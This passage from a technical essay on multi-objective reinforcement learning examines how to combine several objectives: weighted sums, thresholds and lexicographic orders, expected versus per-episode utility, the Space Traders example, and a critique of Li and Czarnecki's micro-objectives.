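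To get a complete ranking, the designer needs a *scalarisation*, a utility function u that turns the list of scores into one number. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) focuses on functions that never rank a policy below one that it matches or beats on every objective. Such a function respects dominance and also ranks the pairs of policies that dominance leaves unranked.

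The table applies equally to the taxi and the maze, so the difference between the two tasks has to come from the combination rule.

### Weights, thresholds and tie-breakers

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, J₁ + w J₂. A second rule sets a threshold, for example by choosing the policy with the highest J₁ among those with J₂ of at least 0.95. A *lexicographic order* ranks policies by one objective and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second.

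| Rule | Direct route | Route through ψ | Gives the right route for |
|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ + 0.1 J₂ | 0.59 | 0.49 | The maze |
| J₁ + 0.25 J₂ | 0.59 | 0.64 | The taxi, at this distance |
| Highest J₁ with J₂ ≥ 0.95 | Not allowed | 0.39 | The taxi |
| J₁ first, J₂ to break ties | 0.59, then 0 | 0.39, then 1 | The maze |

Weighting the subgoal lets the learner give it up for a higher return on the main objective. With w = 0.1, a perfect learner leaves the passenger behind, because the detour lowers J₁ by about 0.20 and the pick-up adds only 0.1. A weight of 0.25 is enough here, but not if the passenger is 7 steps from the start and 6 from the destination. The route through the pick-up point is then worth 0.28 + 0.25 = 0.53, less than the 0.59 for driving straight to the destination. The one-time bonus had the same weakness for the same reason. If all the objectives use the same discount factor,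 the designer can apply the weights to the rewards at each step and add them to get an ordinary single reward.

A threshold makes the subgoal a requirement, so the direct route isn't allowed however far away the passenger is. The designer also has to state how reliably the pick-up must happen, which a weight doesn't specify. A common version, *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, compares policies first on J₂, counting anything above the threshold as equal to it, and breaks ties on J₁. It can therefore rank policies even when none reaches the threshold.

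A lexicographic order with J₁ first suits a hint, because the agent never gives up any of the main goal for the subgoal. If the maze had two 6-step routes and only one passed the landmark, the agent would choose that one. The order also ranks an agent that finds the landmark and then gets lost above one that never leaves the start. The tie-breaker is part of the global objective, since it can change which policy is best, but it only affects the choice between policies that do equally well on the main goal. In practice, the designer also has to choose a tolerance for ties, as Watson and colleagues did.

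All of these rules specify the relative importance of a stage, which Li and Czarnecki found missing from hierarchical frameworks.

### The average trip and each trip

The threshold of 0.95 lets the taxi skip some pick-ups. If it picks up its passenger on a random 95% of trips and takes the direct route on the rest, it meets the threshold exactly, and its J₁ is 0.95 × 0.387 + 0.05 × 0.590 ≈ 0.398, slightly more than the 0.387 it would get by always making the pick-up. A perfect learner would therefore leave 5% of passengers behind.

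This happens because the rule looks only at averages. If G is the vector of returns from one episode, the designer can apply the utility function in two places:

- u(E[G]), the utility of the expected returns, which researchers call the *scalarised expected return*;
- E[u(G)], the expected utility of each episode's returns, or *expected scalarised return*.

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with a commuter and a patient. A commuter who wants to spend less time travelling can judge a route by its average travel time and accept a rare bad day. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about the balance of cure and side effects in that one case.

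The passenger is in the same position as the patient. Suppose the utility of a trip is its discounted arrival reward if the taxi made the pick-up, and 0 otherwise. The direct route then scores 0, a policy that always makes the pick-up scores 0.39, and one that makes it 95% of the time scores 0.37. This utility closes the loophole and gives the same scores as the taxi's reward machine.

When the utility is a weighted sum, the utility of the expected returns and the expected utility rank behaviours the same way. For other utilities, they can favour quite different behaviour. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a utility that adds the logarithms of two returns and so favours balance. Its results are consistent with an example in which three actions lead to total returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Tossing a coin between the first and third gives expected returns of (5,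 5), which have a utility of log 25, compared with log 16 for (4, 4). But every episode then ends in (9, 1) or (1, 9), each with a utility of only log 9, so the second action has the highest expected utility.

### Why choosing step by step can fail

Most learning methods choose an action in each state by comparing the values of what could follow. This can produce the wrong policy when the environment is random and the objective includes a threshold on expected returns. Ding and colleagues studied the problem in Space Traders, a small task in which a ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg, the agent chooses one of three ways to travel.

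| Action | Chance of success on either leg | Average time, A to B | Average time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

A failure on either leg ends the trip. With two states and three actions in each, there are nine deterministic policies. The next table gives each policy's chance of completing the whole trip and its average time.

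| Action at A | Indirect at B | Direct at B | Teleport at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 22 | 90%, 19.9 | 85%, 12 |
| Direct | 90%, 14.5 | 81%, 12.6 | 76.5%, 5.5 |
| Teleport | 85%, 8.5 | 76.5%, 6.7 | 72.25%, 0 |

The objective is to take as little time as possible while completing at least 88% of trips. Only three policies meet the threshold, and the fastest is to fly direct to B and return indirectly.

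An agent that chooses step by step always returns from B by the direct route, because that route succeeds 90% of the time, above the 88% threshold, and is faster than the indirect one. It can then meet the threshold from A only by flying out indirectly, which gives an average time of 19.9 instead of 14.5.

This is a mistake because 90% is enough at B only if no ships were lost on the way there. If the agent flew there directly, a tenth of its trips have already failed, and losing 10% of the remaining ships lowers the total success rate to 81%. The agent can't see this from the current trip, because a ship that reaches B hasn't failed. To choose correctly at B, it has to account for the trips that never get there.

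The problem doesn't arise with a single reward, because the best way to continue from B doesn't depend on how often other trips fail. With several objectives, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* that if an agent picks an achievable list of returns separately for each state, there may be no single policy that achieves all of them together. In 1982, Douglas White proposed a step-by-step recursion for vector rewards. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (2023) shows that the recursion is invalid under White's assumptions, although it holds when the environment is deterministic.

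### Whole policies as options

Ding and colleagues removed the step-by-step choices by turning each of the nine policies into an option. The agent picks one at A and commits to it for the whole trip. It learns only the success rate and average time of each policy, and applies the threshold to these values. Designers usually add options to speed up learning, but here the options matter because they commit the agent to one policy.

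They compared these *policy options* with the step-by-step method and two attempts to fix it. One fix changed the reward for success to −1 whenever a trip failed, so that the agent's estimate of expected reward at B reflected the risk it had taken on the way. The other kept statistics on how often trips reached each state and what happened on trips that didn't. Each method had 20 training runs of 20,000 episodes. The table gives the number of runs that ended with the best policy.

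| Method | Constant learning rate | Learning rate reduced to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing step by step | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for failure | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics on other trips | 15 | 20 |
| Policy options | 14 | 20 |

The learning rate controls how far each new result changes the agent's estimates. When it stays constant, a streak of good or bad luck can push an estimate across the threshold. In one run, the policy of flying direct both ways had several lucky trips in a row and for a time appeared best, although its true success rate is 81%. With a single reward, an error this size would do little harm, since the agent would only confuse actions of similar value. Reducing the learning rate to 0 during training removed the noise. The step-by-step agent then settled on the same wrong policy in all 20 runs, so noise was not its main problem.

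The two repairs worked only because they suited this particular task. When Ding and colleagues added a stop on the direct route to B, so that losses came one step later, the penalty for failure never led to the best policy. When they swapped the travel times of the two legs, the best policy became indirect out and direct back, but the agent with statistics on other trips still preferred the previous best policy. Policy options don't depend on such details, because the agent compares complete policies.

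The result also limits an earlier finding about options. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent with a single reward never does worse by reconsidering its option at every step. In Space Traders, an agent that chooses the best policy but reconsiders at B switches to flying direct, and its success rate falls below the threshold.

The method doesn't scale as it stands, because the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Ten states with three actions each give 59,049 policies. Dietterich's taxi task, with 500 states and six actions, has 6⁵⁰⁰, a 390-digit number. In the thesis that preceded this study, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, Ding (2022) gives self-driving cars as an example of a task that combines several goals with a random environment. Listing every policy for such a task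 is infeasible. A designer who knows the stages could instead supply a short list of complete plans. The agent would still avoid the error at B, but the best policy might not be on the list.

### When the best policy needs chance or memory

With a single reward, the best policy needs neither randomness nor memory, but with several objectives it may need one or both. Ding and colleagues considered only deterministic policies in Space Traders, but a randomized policy does better. Suppose the agent always returns indirectly, and flies out by teleport on 80% of trips and indirectly on the other 20%. Its success rate is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 100% = 88%, and its average time is 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 22 = 11.2, compared with 14.5 for the best deterministic policy.

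A weighted sum can't always replace a threshold. Suppose the agent in this example maximises w × (success rate) − (average time). Direct out and indirect back beats teleporting out only if w is above 120, and beats flying indirectly both ways only if w is below 75. So no weight makes this policy the best, even though none of the other eight dominates it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies in this way when the agent has to be deterministic.

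Feinstein and colleagues repeat a simpler example from Chatterjee et al. (2006). An agent chooses once between two actions, each of which leads to a lasting cost on a different objective. With γ = 0.9, the total costs are (9, 0) or (0, 9). Choosing by coin toss gives expected costs of (4.5, 4.5), a Pareto-optimal result that no deterministic policy can match.

An agent can sometimes use memory instead of randomness. The 2014 survey adapts an example by White with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the agent has to use the same action for ever, all three choices are Pareto-optimal. With γ = 0.9, always taking the third has a value of (10, 10). Alternating between the first two has a value of about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives, but the agent has to remember its last action. An agent without this memory can toss a coin at each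 step to choose between the first two, for an expected value of (15, 15). More generally, *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) cites earlier work proving that Pareto-optimal policies for discounted rewards don't need memory if the agent can randomise. Other objectives can require both memory and randomness, as in an example from *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), where the agent must have some chance of returning to one target for ever and some chance of doing the same with another.

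The survey points out that it may be wrong to choose a patient's treatment at random. Randomness also does little for an agent judged on each episode separately, which may need to remember the rewards it has already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which the first step has a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability. At the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. The utility of an episode is the smaller of its total rewards on the two objectives. An agent that remembers the first reward can always choose the other one and score 4. Without that memory, it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

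The usual solution is to add the rewards received so far to the state. The agent then needs its rewards after training as well, because its decisions depend on them, which Vamplew and Foale say earlier work had overlooked. A taxi that learned with a pick-up sensor in a simulator can't follow the same policy on the street without one. The agent can use a model to predict the rewards, but in the example the model would predict the average, (2, 2), after the first step, which doesn't help the agent choose. If the designer knows the real rewards will be missing, it is better to train the agent with the predicted ones from the start, so that it learns to avoid situations where it would have to guess.

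### Current methods

Much recent work aims to cover the whole Pareto front so that the designer can choose a trade-off after training. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) do this with one neural network that takes the designer's preferences as an input. They use a utility that depends mainly on whichever objective falls furthest short of an ideal value, because weighted sums tend to find only the corners of the front. They prove that, in small tasks, each set of preferences has exactly one best list of returns under this utility, and that this list changes gradually as the preferences change. On eight benchmark tasks, their method had the best average rank among recent methods by *hypervolume*, a measure of how much of the space of possible returns the policies dominate. *PCHC* (2026) applies the same general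 approach to two control tasks for humanoid robots and describes finding the exact front there as practically infeasible.

Covering the front is useful when the designer wants a trade-off. For the taxi, the points between the two corners are policies that collect the passenger on only some trips, and these policies are useless to a designer who requires the pick-up.

Kim and colleagues deal with both utility criteria in one method, which learns from recorded data. Their objective is

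G( E[ F(R) ] )

where R is the vector of returns from an episode, F applies utilities to each episode, and G combines their averages. The agent's state includes the rewards so far, and its reward for each step is the resulting change in F. These changes add up to F(R) over the episode, much as the terms of a potential cancel along a trajectory. To handle G, the method optimises how often the whole policy visits each state and takes each action, and so avoids the purely local choices that fail in Space Traders. It requires G to be concave, meaning that further gains in an average count for less and less, and the best policy may be random.

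Some tasks need utilities on more than two time scales. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three employees who share three jobs involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day, a moderate total over a month and a small average over years can each do harm, and none of the standard criteria covers all three. Mertens and colleagues multiplied the three utilities and used an evolutionary method to search for a good policy. The resulting policy mostly gave the most dangerous job to the least experienced employee, while the agent trained on monthly totals alone had rotated the jobs. They conclude that the field lacks proper methods for such problems. The example also shows that including every concern as an objective doesn't protect each one, since under their combination rule the agent could sacrifice one employee for the other two.

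The closest link between options and several objectives in recent work is the *option keyboard*. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of base policies, each trained for a different weighting of the objectives. A higher-level policy chooses new weights in every state, and the agent takes the action with the highest score under those weights across all the base policies. For example, a taxi could put all the weight on the pick-up until the passenger is aboard, and then all of it on the destination.

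Alegre and colleagues' algorithm adds a base policy only when the existing ones can't produce the best behaviour for some weighting of the objectives. They prove that the finished set can produce the best behaviour for every weighted sum of the objectives, and that it never needs more base policies than the standard approach, which stores a best policy for each weighting that requires a different one. In a mining task with three objectives, two or three base policies gave nearly optimal results. In a highway driving task, the agent tended to keep the same base policy for about ten steps at a time, so it behaved much as if it were using options, although it chose new weights at every step. They leave learned stopping rules to future work.

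They also tested a task in which the agent had to collect every item of one type before any of another. No fixed weighting expresses this order. The agent learned it by changing its weights during the task, while an ordinary agent trained from scratch failed. The researchers specified the order in a separate reward, which they used to train the higher-level policy. By the test of perfect learning, the changing weights are therefore part of the agent's behaviour, not its objective.

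## Micro-objectives

Li and Czarnecki propose writing the stages of a task directly into the global objective, which they describe as multi-objective learning taken to its extreme. A *micro-objective* covers one event, such as picking up the passenger, and its score depends only on whether that event happens, whereas a single objective in ordinary multi-objective learning can mix several concerns.

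There are two reasons for this design. Hierarchical methods leave the stages out of the objective, and an expected return does not show how the results are distributed. The second reason explains why the scores are 0 or 1.

### Two investment plans

Their example is a single choice between two investments.

| | Gain | Loss | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10, with probability 0.9 | 10, with probability 0.1 | 8 |
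| Plan 2 | 20, with probability 0.7 | 20, with probability 0.3 | 8 |

An investor who can't afford to lose more than 15 should choose plan 1. But J assigns the same value to both plans and to every random mixture of them.

Li and Czarnecki consider two existing remedies. The designer can change the reward, for instance by subtracting the square of any loss beyond 15. A loss of 20 then counts as −45, and plan 2 is worth only 0.5. Choosing a penalty is easy here, but in a task like driving, where many concerns conflict, penalties that balance them all are hard to find. The designer can also account for the variance of the return, but two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still differ.

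Their own remedy is to allow only returns of 0 and 1. The mean of such a return is the probability of a 1, which fully determines its distribution, so averaging loses nothing. The four outcomes become four events. Plan 1 has the probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and plan 2 has (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3). The designer then decides how to rank lists of this kind. Ranking them by

10 (v₁ − v₂) + 20 (v₃ − v₄)

gives the same ranking as the expected return. To protect the investor, the designer can add that a policy ranks lower if v₄, the chance of losing 20, is too high.

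If plan 2 has the higher expected return, the cap can make it best to choose between the plans at random. Suppose plan 2's gain is 25 instead of 20, which makes its expected return 11.5, and the designer caps the chance of its loss at 0.06. A policy that takes plan 2 with probability q loses 20 with probability 0.3q, so q can be at most 0.2. The best policy takes plan 2 with probability 0.2, for an expected return of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 11.5 = 8.7. A policy that always takes the same plan can earn at most 8 on average without breaking the cap.

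No extra penalty x on the loss would make this policy the only optimal one. Plan 2 would be worth 11.5 − 0.3x, so the agent would always take it if x were below about 11.7 and never take it if x were above that. At the boundary, all mixtures of the plans would be worth the same.

In Li and Czarnecki's version of the cap, a policy also ranks lower if its chance of loss exactly equals the limit. There would then be no best policy here, since 0.19 is better than 0.18, 0.199 is better still, and 0.2 is too high. The designer should therefore allow a chance of loss equal to the limit. The cap applies only to the risk before the random draw, so an investor who draws plan 2 still has a 30% chance of a loss they can't afford.

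The example makes a good case for limits on the probability of an event. Li and Czarnecki acknowledge that earlier researchers used such limits, but consider those methods too specialised to replace the standard objective. They add a beginning and a deadline for each event.

### The parts of a micro-objective

A micro-objective has three parts:

- a *start set*, which contains the histories that make it active;
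- an *end set*, which contains the histories in which the event has happened;
- a time limit.

A history is everything that has happened so far in the task. An event can therefore be simple, like entering a square, or depend on the past, like arriving with a passenger picked up earlier.

During the task, each micro-objective works as follows:

1. When the history is in the start set and the micro-objective isn't already active, it becomes active and its timer starts.
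2. If the history enters the end set while the micro-objective is active, it ends with a return of 1.
3. If the time limit passes or the whole task ends first, it ends with a return of 0.
4. It can become active again later in the same task.

A policy's score on a micro-objective is its expected return from the task's starting states. If the micro-objective is active several times in one run, Li and Czarnecki average the returns, so returns of 0, 0 and 1 give a score of 1/3.

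The designer completes the objective by choosing an order over the lists of scores. If the order is partial, every policy that no other policy beats counts as optimal.

Li and Czarnecki chose the parts to resemble those of an option.

| Option | Micro-objective |
|---|---|
| Initiation set: states where the option may start | Start set: histories that make it active |
| Policy to follow while running | None |
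| Stopping rule: chance of ending in each state | End set and time limit |
| No score of its own | Return of 1 or 0 |

The main difference between a micro-objective and an option is that a micro-objective has no policy. The designer specifies what a stage should achieve, and the agent has to find out how to achieve it. An option also runs only when a higher-level policy chooses it, while a micro-objective becomes active automatically, and several can be active at once. If an option and a micro-objective start and end in the same places, the order over scores shows how much the option matters to the whole task.

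### The taxi and the maze

For the taxi, Li and Czarnecki define two micro-objectives, written here as (start set, end set, time limit):

(s₀, ψ, T₁) and (ψ, s₁, T₂)

The first is to get from the start to the pick-up point, and the second is to get from there to the destination. With v₁ and v₂ as the scores, a policy π′ is at least as good as π exactly when

v₁(π) ≤ v₁(π′) and v₂(π) ≤ v₂(π′)

Suppose both time limits are 10 steps. As before, the pick-up point is 4 steps from the start and 6 from the destination.

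| Policy | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0 | Never active |
| Through ψ to s₁ | 1 | 1 |
| To ψ, then stay there | 1 | 0 |

The route through ψ is best for any missing value between 0 and 1 in the first row. The pick-up is part of the global objective by the test of perfect learning. Speed matters only for meeting the time limits, so a taxi that takes 9 steps for each stage scores as well as one that takes the shortest route.

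The maze has a third micro-objective, (s₀, s₁, T₃), for reaching the goal by any route. Its score v₃ comes first in the order, and the other two only break ties. So π′ is at least as good as π when

v₃(π) < v₃(π′), or v₃(π) = v₃(π′) with v₁(π) ≤ v₁(π′) and v₂(π) ≤ v₂(π′)

Li and Czarnecki intend the routes to and from ψ only as help for exploration, but whether they have only that role depends on the time limit. If T₃ is 8, the direct route is best because it takes 6 steps, while the route through ψ takes 10 and fails. If T₃ is 12, both routes reach the goal in time and v₃ is 1 for both. A perfect learner then uses the tie-breakers and takes the 10-step route because it passes the landmark.

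A lexicographic order was safe for this maze when the first objective was a discounted return, because the faster route scored higher, but scores based on 0 and 1 produce many more ties. The designer can tighten the time limit, but this requires some knowledge of the route lengths. Leaving the landmark out of the order also works, but then the landmark gives the agent no guidance.

### Did earlier methods leave out the stages?

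Li and Czarnecki examine four hierarchical frameworks: options, hierarchical abstract machines, MAXQ and feudal learning. All four leave the stages out of the objective.

That isn't true of all earlier work. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines in 2018, and the taxi's reward machine does make the pick-up a requirement. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) is an even closer predecessor. It uses a variant of temporal logic to write the taxi task as "eventually pick up the passenger, and from then on eventually deliver". Each "eventually" has a time window that closes with a fixed probability at every step, and a policy's score is the probability that it satisfies the formula. This objective already combines stages, deadlines and all-or-nothing success.

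Littman and colleagues also give a stronger argument than the investment example for scoring events instead of adding up rewards. An agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state, and it has two actions. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second traps the agent in a bad state for ever with probability p, and otherwise avoids bad states. The second action is better for any p below 1, because the first never succeeds.

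Suppose the goal has a reward of 1, each step in a bad state costs r, and γ is 0.8. Being stuck for ever then costs as much as 5 undiscounted steps, and the second action has the higher return only if

r (1 − 5p) > 0.8p

With p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 works. With p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The designer cares whether the agent ever touches a bad state, but the reward depends on how long it stays there. The solution is to add one bit to the state to record whether the agent has already touched a bad state.

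Neither predecessor scores each stage separately. Suppose one taxi makes 90% of its pick-ups and then completes 80% of the drives, while another makes 80% of its pick-ups and completes 90% of the drives. Each delivers 72% of its passengers. A machine that rewards only delivery would score them the same, apart from differences in speed. Extra rewards for the pick-up would give that stage more weight but couldn't set a minimum standard for it. With micro-objectives, the designer can require a pick-up on at least 85% of trips. This answers Li and Czarnecki's question of how well the agent should learn each stage, and it is the most distinctive part of their proposal.

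### Is it more than multi-objective learning?

Li and Czarnecki also argue that existing multi-objective learning doesn't cover their proposal, because its objectives have no way of ending. That is true if the state definition stays the same, but a designer can expand it.

The designer uses the product construction again, adding for each micro-objective a flag that shows whether it is active, a timer, and any memory needed to recognise the start and end sets. The agent then receives a reward of 1 on that objective for any step that enters the end set while the flag is on. If the micro-objective starts at most once per run, the expected undiscounted return equals the probability of success, as in the original definition.

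Tracking micro-objectives can add many states. With a limit of 20 steps, a flag and timer have 21 possible settings, one for inactive and 20 for the time elapsed. Two such micro-objectives multiply the number of states by up to 441, so the 500 states of Dietterich's taxi task could become as many as 220,500. The random time windows of Littman and colleagues avoid most of this growth because a window has the same chance of closing at every step. The state therefore doesn't need a timer, and two flags give at most 2,000 states.

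Earlier work also ranked policies by a list of event probabilities. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent choosing between three actions, which reach two targets with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). The designer sets a minimum probability for each event, and an algorithm determines whether any policy meets all the minimums. The algorithm enlarges the state until every event amounts to reaching a particular set of states, then solves a system of linear inequalities, all in time polynomial in the size of the environment. A designer who knows the environment could therefore use the method to plan for micro-objectives that start only once.

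Micro-objectives that can start repeatedly are harder to convert, because the average of their returns isn't a sum of rewards. But Li and Czarnecki assume that the whole task has a time limit, which bounds the numbers of starts and successes. The designer can add both numbers to the state and give their ratio as a reward on the last step. So with enough memory in the state, a micro-objective is an ordinary objective. The proposal then offers only a format for writing objectives, in which the designer names one event at a time, with its own start and deadline, and then ranks the events.

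### The trouble with averaging

An average does not reflect the number of attempts. Suppose the event is delivering a parcel. One agent tries once and succeeds, while another tries ten times and succeeds nine times. The table compares the average with two other ways of scoring the agents.

| Scoring rule | 1 success in 1 attempt | 9 successes in 10 | No attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.9 | Undefined |
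| Number of successes | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Minus the number of failures | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The agent that delivered one parcel has a better average than the one that delivered nine. An agent could raise its average by stopping after an early success. It could also offset a failure with easy attempts if part of the start set is next to the end set.

Averaging also brings back the problem that returns of 0 and 1 were meant to solve. A score of 0.5 could come from an agent that succeeds in one of two attempts on every run, or from one that succeeds in both attempts on half of its runs and in neither on the rest. The score does not show the difference between these distributions, just as J did not for the investment plans.

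A policy that never activates a micro-objective has no defined score on it, and any default score can cause problems. Suppose an accident blocks the taxi's road from ψ to the destination on 20% of trips. The route through ψ then scores (1, 0.8). With a default of 0, the direct route scores (0, 0) and is worse. With a default of 1, the direct route scores (0, 1), so neither route dominates the other and leaving the passenger behind counts as optimal.

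A score of 0 is wrong for other events. Consider a self-driving car with a micro-objective that starts when a pedestrian steps into the road and succeeds if the car stops in time. A car that never meets a pedestrian would score 0, the lowest possible score, so the agent could improve its score by looking for pedestrians. The designer therefore has to choose, for each micro-objective, the score it gets if it never starts.

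There are several possible repairs, each with a cost:

- **Count successes.** This rewards the agent that delivers nine parcels, and it is an ordinary sum of rewards. But it can also encourage the agent to repeat an easy event for ever, like a bonus for every visit to a landmark.
- **Use only the first attempt.** The return is again 0 or 1, so its mean determines its distribution. This suits a taxi with one passenger but not one that works all day.
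- **Add a micro-objective for starting.** The taxi already has one, since completing the first stage activates the second. This is why the direct route loses in the original example whatever its missing score.
- **Score only the runs in which an attempt occurs.** This excludes policies that never make an attempt, but an agent can still avoid attempts that are likely to fail.

*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) shows how odd the last kind of objective can be. In its example, the score is the average reward over only the runs that reach a goal. Each run starts with a coin toss. On heads, the agent gets a reward and reaches the goal. On tails, it can go to the goal, which earns nothing, or gamble. Each gamble earns 1, but half the time it also ends the run in failure.

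Suppose the reward on heads is 1. An agent that never gambles scores 0.5. An agent that always gambles scores 1, because it eventually fails on every tails run and only the heads runs count. The best policy gambles exactly three times and then goes to the goal, for a score of 1.22. If the reward on heads were 0, the best policy would gamble twice. After tails, the agent therefore has to count its gambles, and the right number depends on a reward it can no longer get.

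Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether a policy can beat a given score of this kind is PSPACE-complete even in environments without loops, so a fast general method is unlikely. They cite a polynomial-time method for the simpler problem of maximising the probability of one event given another. This method would be enough for a single micro-objective that starts at most once.

For tasks that go on indefinitely, the designer could divide total successes by total attempts. *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2024) proves that, for a long-run ratio of reward to cost, some policy without memory or randomness is optimal. Using totals stops a quiet day from counting as much as a busy one. If a taxi succeeds in its only attempt on Monday and one of nine on Tuesday, the average of the two daily rates is 0.56, but the overall success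 rate is 0.2. A few certain successes still score higher on this ratio than many likely ones.

### What the generality proof establishes

Li and Czarnecki argue that their formulation is at least as general as standard reinforcement learning. For any environment and any policy π* that assigns one action to each state, they construct micro-objectives that make π* optimal, one for each state s. The micro-objective for s starts when the agent is in s, succeeds if the agent takes the action π*(s), and has a time limit of one step. One policy is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on every micro-objective.

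The construction builds the desired policy into the events. For Dietterich's taxi task, the designer would have to write 500 micro-objectives, each naming the correct action in one state. A designer who could do this would not need learning. An ordinary reward can encode the policy in the same way, since a reward of 1 for every step that follows π* also makes π* optimal. The proof therefore establishes what micro-objectives can express, but not how easy they are to design.

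The proof also depends on the score for states that the agent never visits. Suppose an unused micro-objective counts as 0, and a task has three states, A, B and C. From A, the agent can stop or move to C. From C, it can only move to B. From B, it can stop or move to A. The task starts in A or B with equal probability, and the designer wants the agent to stop immediately. Another agent instead leaves its starting state and stops when it reaches the other of A and B.

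| Policy | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Move on first, then stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second policy takes the wrong action in its first state and the right action in the other, so it does as well as the desired policy on A and B. It also scores on C, where it has only one possible action, so the desired policy is not optimal. If an unused micro-objective counts as 1 instead, the desired policy scores 1 everywhere and the proof works.

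Li and Czarnecki then show how to translate any reward function into micro-objectives, which requires the opposite convention. They define an event for every possible step at every time, multiply each event's score by the discounted reward for that step, and add up the results. Suppose the agent reaches a certain state at time 0 on 10% of runs and always takes a step there with a reward of 5. This step should add 0.5 to the expected return, and it does if the event counts as 0 on the other 90% of runs. If the event counts as 1 on those runs, the step adds 5.

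The translation is the more informative result because it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. But it needs many events. A 100-step version of Dietterich's taxi task has 500 × 6 × 100 = 300,000 combinations of state, action and time, even before distinguishing them by next state. Li and Czarnecki list a compact way to represent similar micro-objectives as future work.

### When the best policy needs memory or randomness

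The best policy for a set of micro-objectives may have to be random, as it was for the capped investment. Li and Czarnecki give a simpler case, in which an agent chooses once between two actions that lead to different states. Reaching each state is a micro-objective, and the designer ranks policies by the product of the two scores, v₁v₂. If the agent always takes the same action, one score is 0, and so is the product. If it takes the first action with probability q, the product is q(1 − q), which is highest, at 0.25, when q = 0.5.

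Randomness is needed here because the designer ranks policies by the product of the two scores. If the designer used the sum instead, all the policies would tie. The product also doesn't measure success in any one run, since the agent can never reach both states.

Each event's score determines the distribution of that event, but not how often events happen together. Suppose a taxi collects each of two passengers on half of its trips. It might collect both on half the trips and neither on the rest, or exactly one on every trip. The scores are (0.5, 0.5) either way. A designer who cares about the difference can add "both passengers collected" as a third event, which the definition allows.

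An agent may need memory to do well on its micro-objectives. In one example, the agent starts in s₃ or s₄, each with probability 0.5. Both states lead to s₀, where the agent chooses between going to s₁ and s₂. One micro-objective is to get from s₃ to s₂, and the other is to get from s₄ to s₁. An agent that remembers where it started succeeds every time, but one that sees only s₀ can't do well on both because it has to behave the same way whichever micro-objective is active.

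The flags described earlier solve this problem by showing which micro-objective is active. More generally, *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* proves that policies need no further memory if they can be random and every event amounts to reaching a set of states. Li and Czarnecki conclude from their two examples together that an agent working with the original state may need both memory and randomness.

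### Algorithms and later work

Li and Czarnecki offer no algorithm for learning from micro-objectives and no experiment, and there appears to be no later work that trains an agent on micro-objectives as they define them. A year earlier, in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they had trained a simulated car with a neural-network version of thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The car learned to change lanes and give way at junctions, and the same policy worked on a ring road not used in training. The method handles ordered objectives with thresholds, which is part of what micro-objectives require. But it chooses actions by comparing values in each state, so it can make the kind of error that occurred in Space Traders.

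The closest follow-up is *Some Insights into Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2020), which replaces the global objective with a series of local goals. Li argues that an agent can't improve within its lifetime if its objective covers that whole lifetime, because it learns the result only at the end. Like a micro-objective, each local goal ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of time.

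In Li's experiment, an agent in a small grid repeatedly fetches food and carries it home, with 24 steps for each attempt. It can go through either of two tunnels, and the left one is the longer route. The agent keeps a pool of policies that have done well on each goal, and tries both altered copies of these and entirely new ones.

Li used the left tunnel as a hint. If the agent ran out of time but had visited the tunnel, it received a reward of 0.6 with probability 0.8 and −0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.44. Reaching the food earned 0.8 through that tunnel and 1 by the shorter route. When the agent generated policies that tended to repeat the same action in similar places, it learned to reach the food every time through the left tunnel after about 50 million steps, and had switched to the shorter route by 90 million. A reward for distance travelled produced reliable success sooner, after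 about 8 million steps.

The tunnel worked as a hint because succeeding by the shorter route earned the highest reward. But without a global objective, there is no way to rank the agent's complete behaviour. An agent that optimises each local goal separately can finish one in a place that makes the next harder, as in the room with two doors. This couldn't happen in the experiment, because each goal was a single square.

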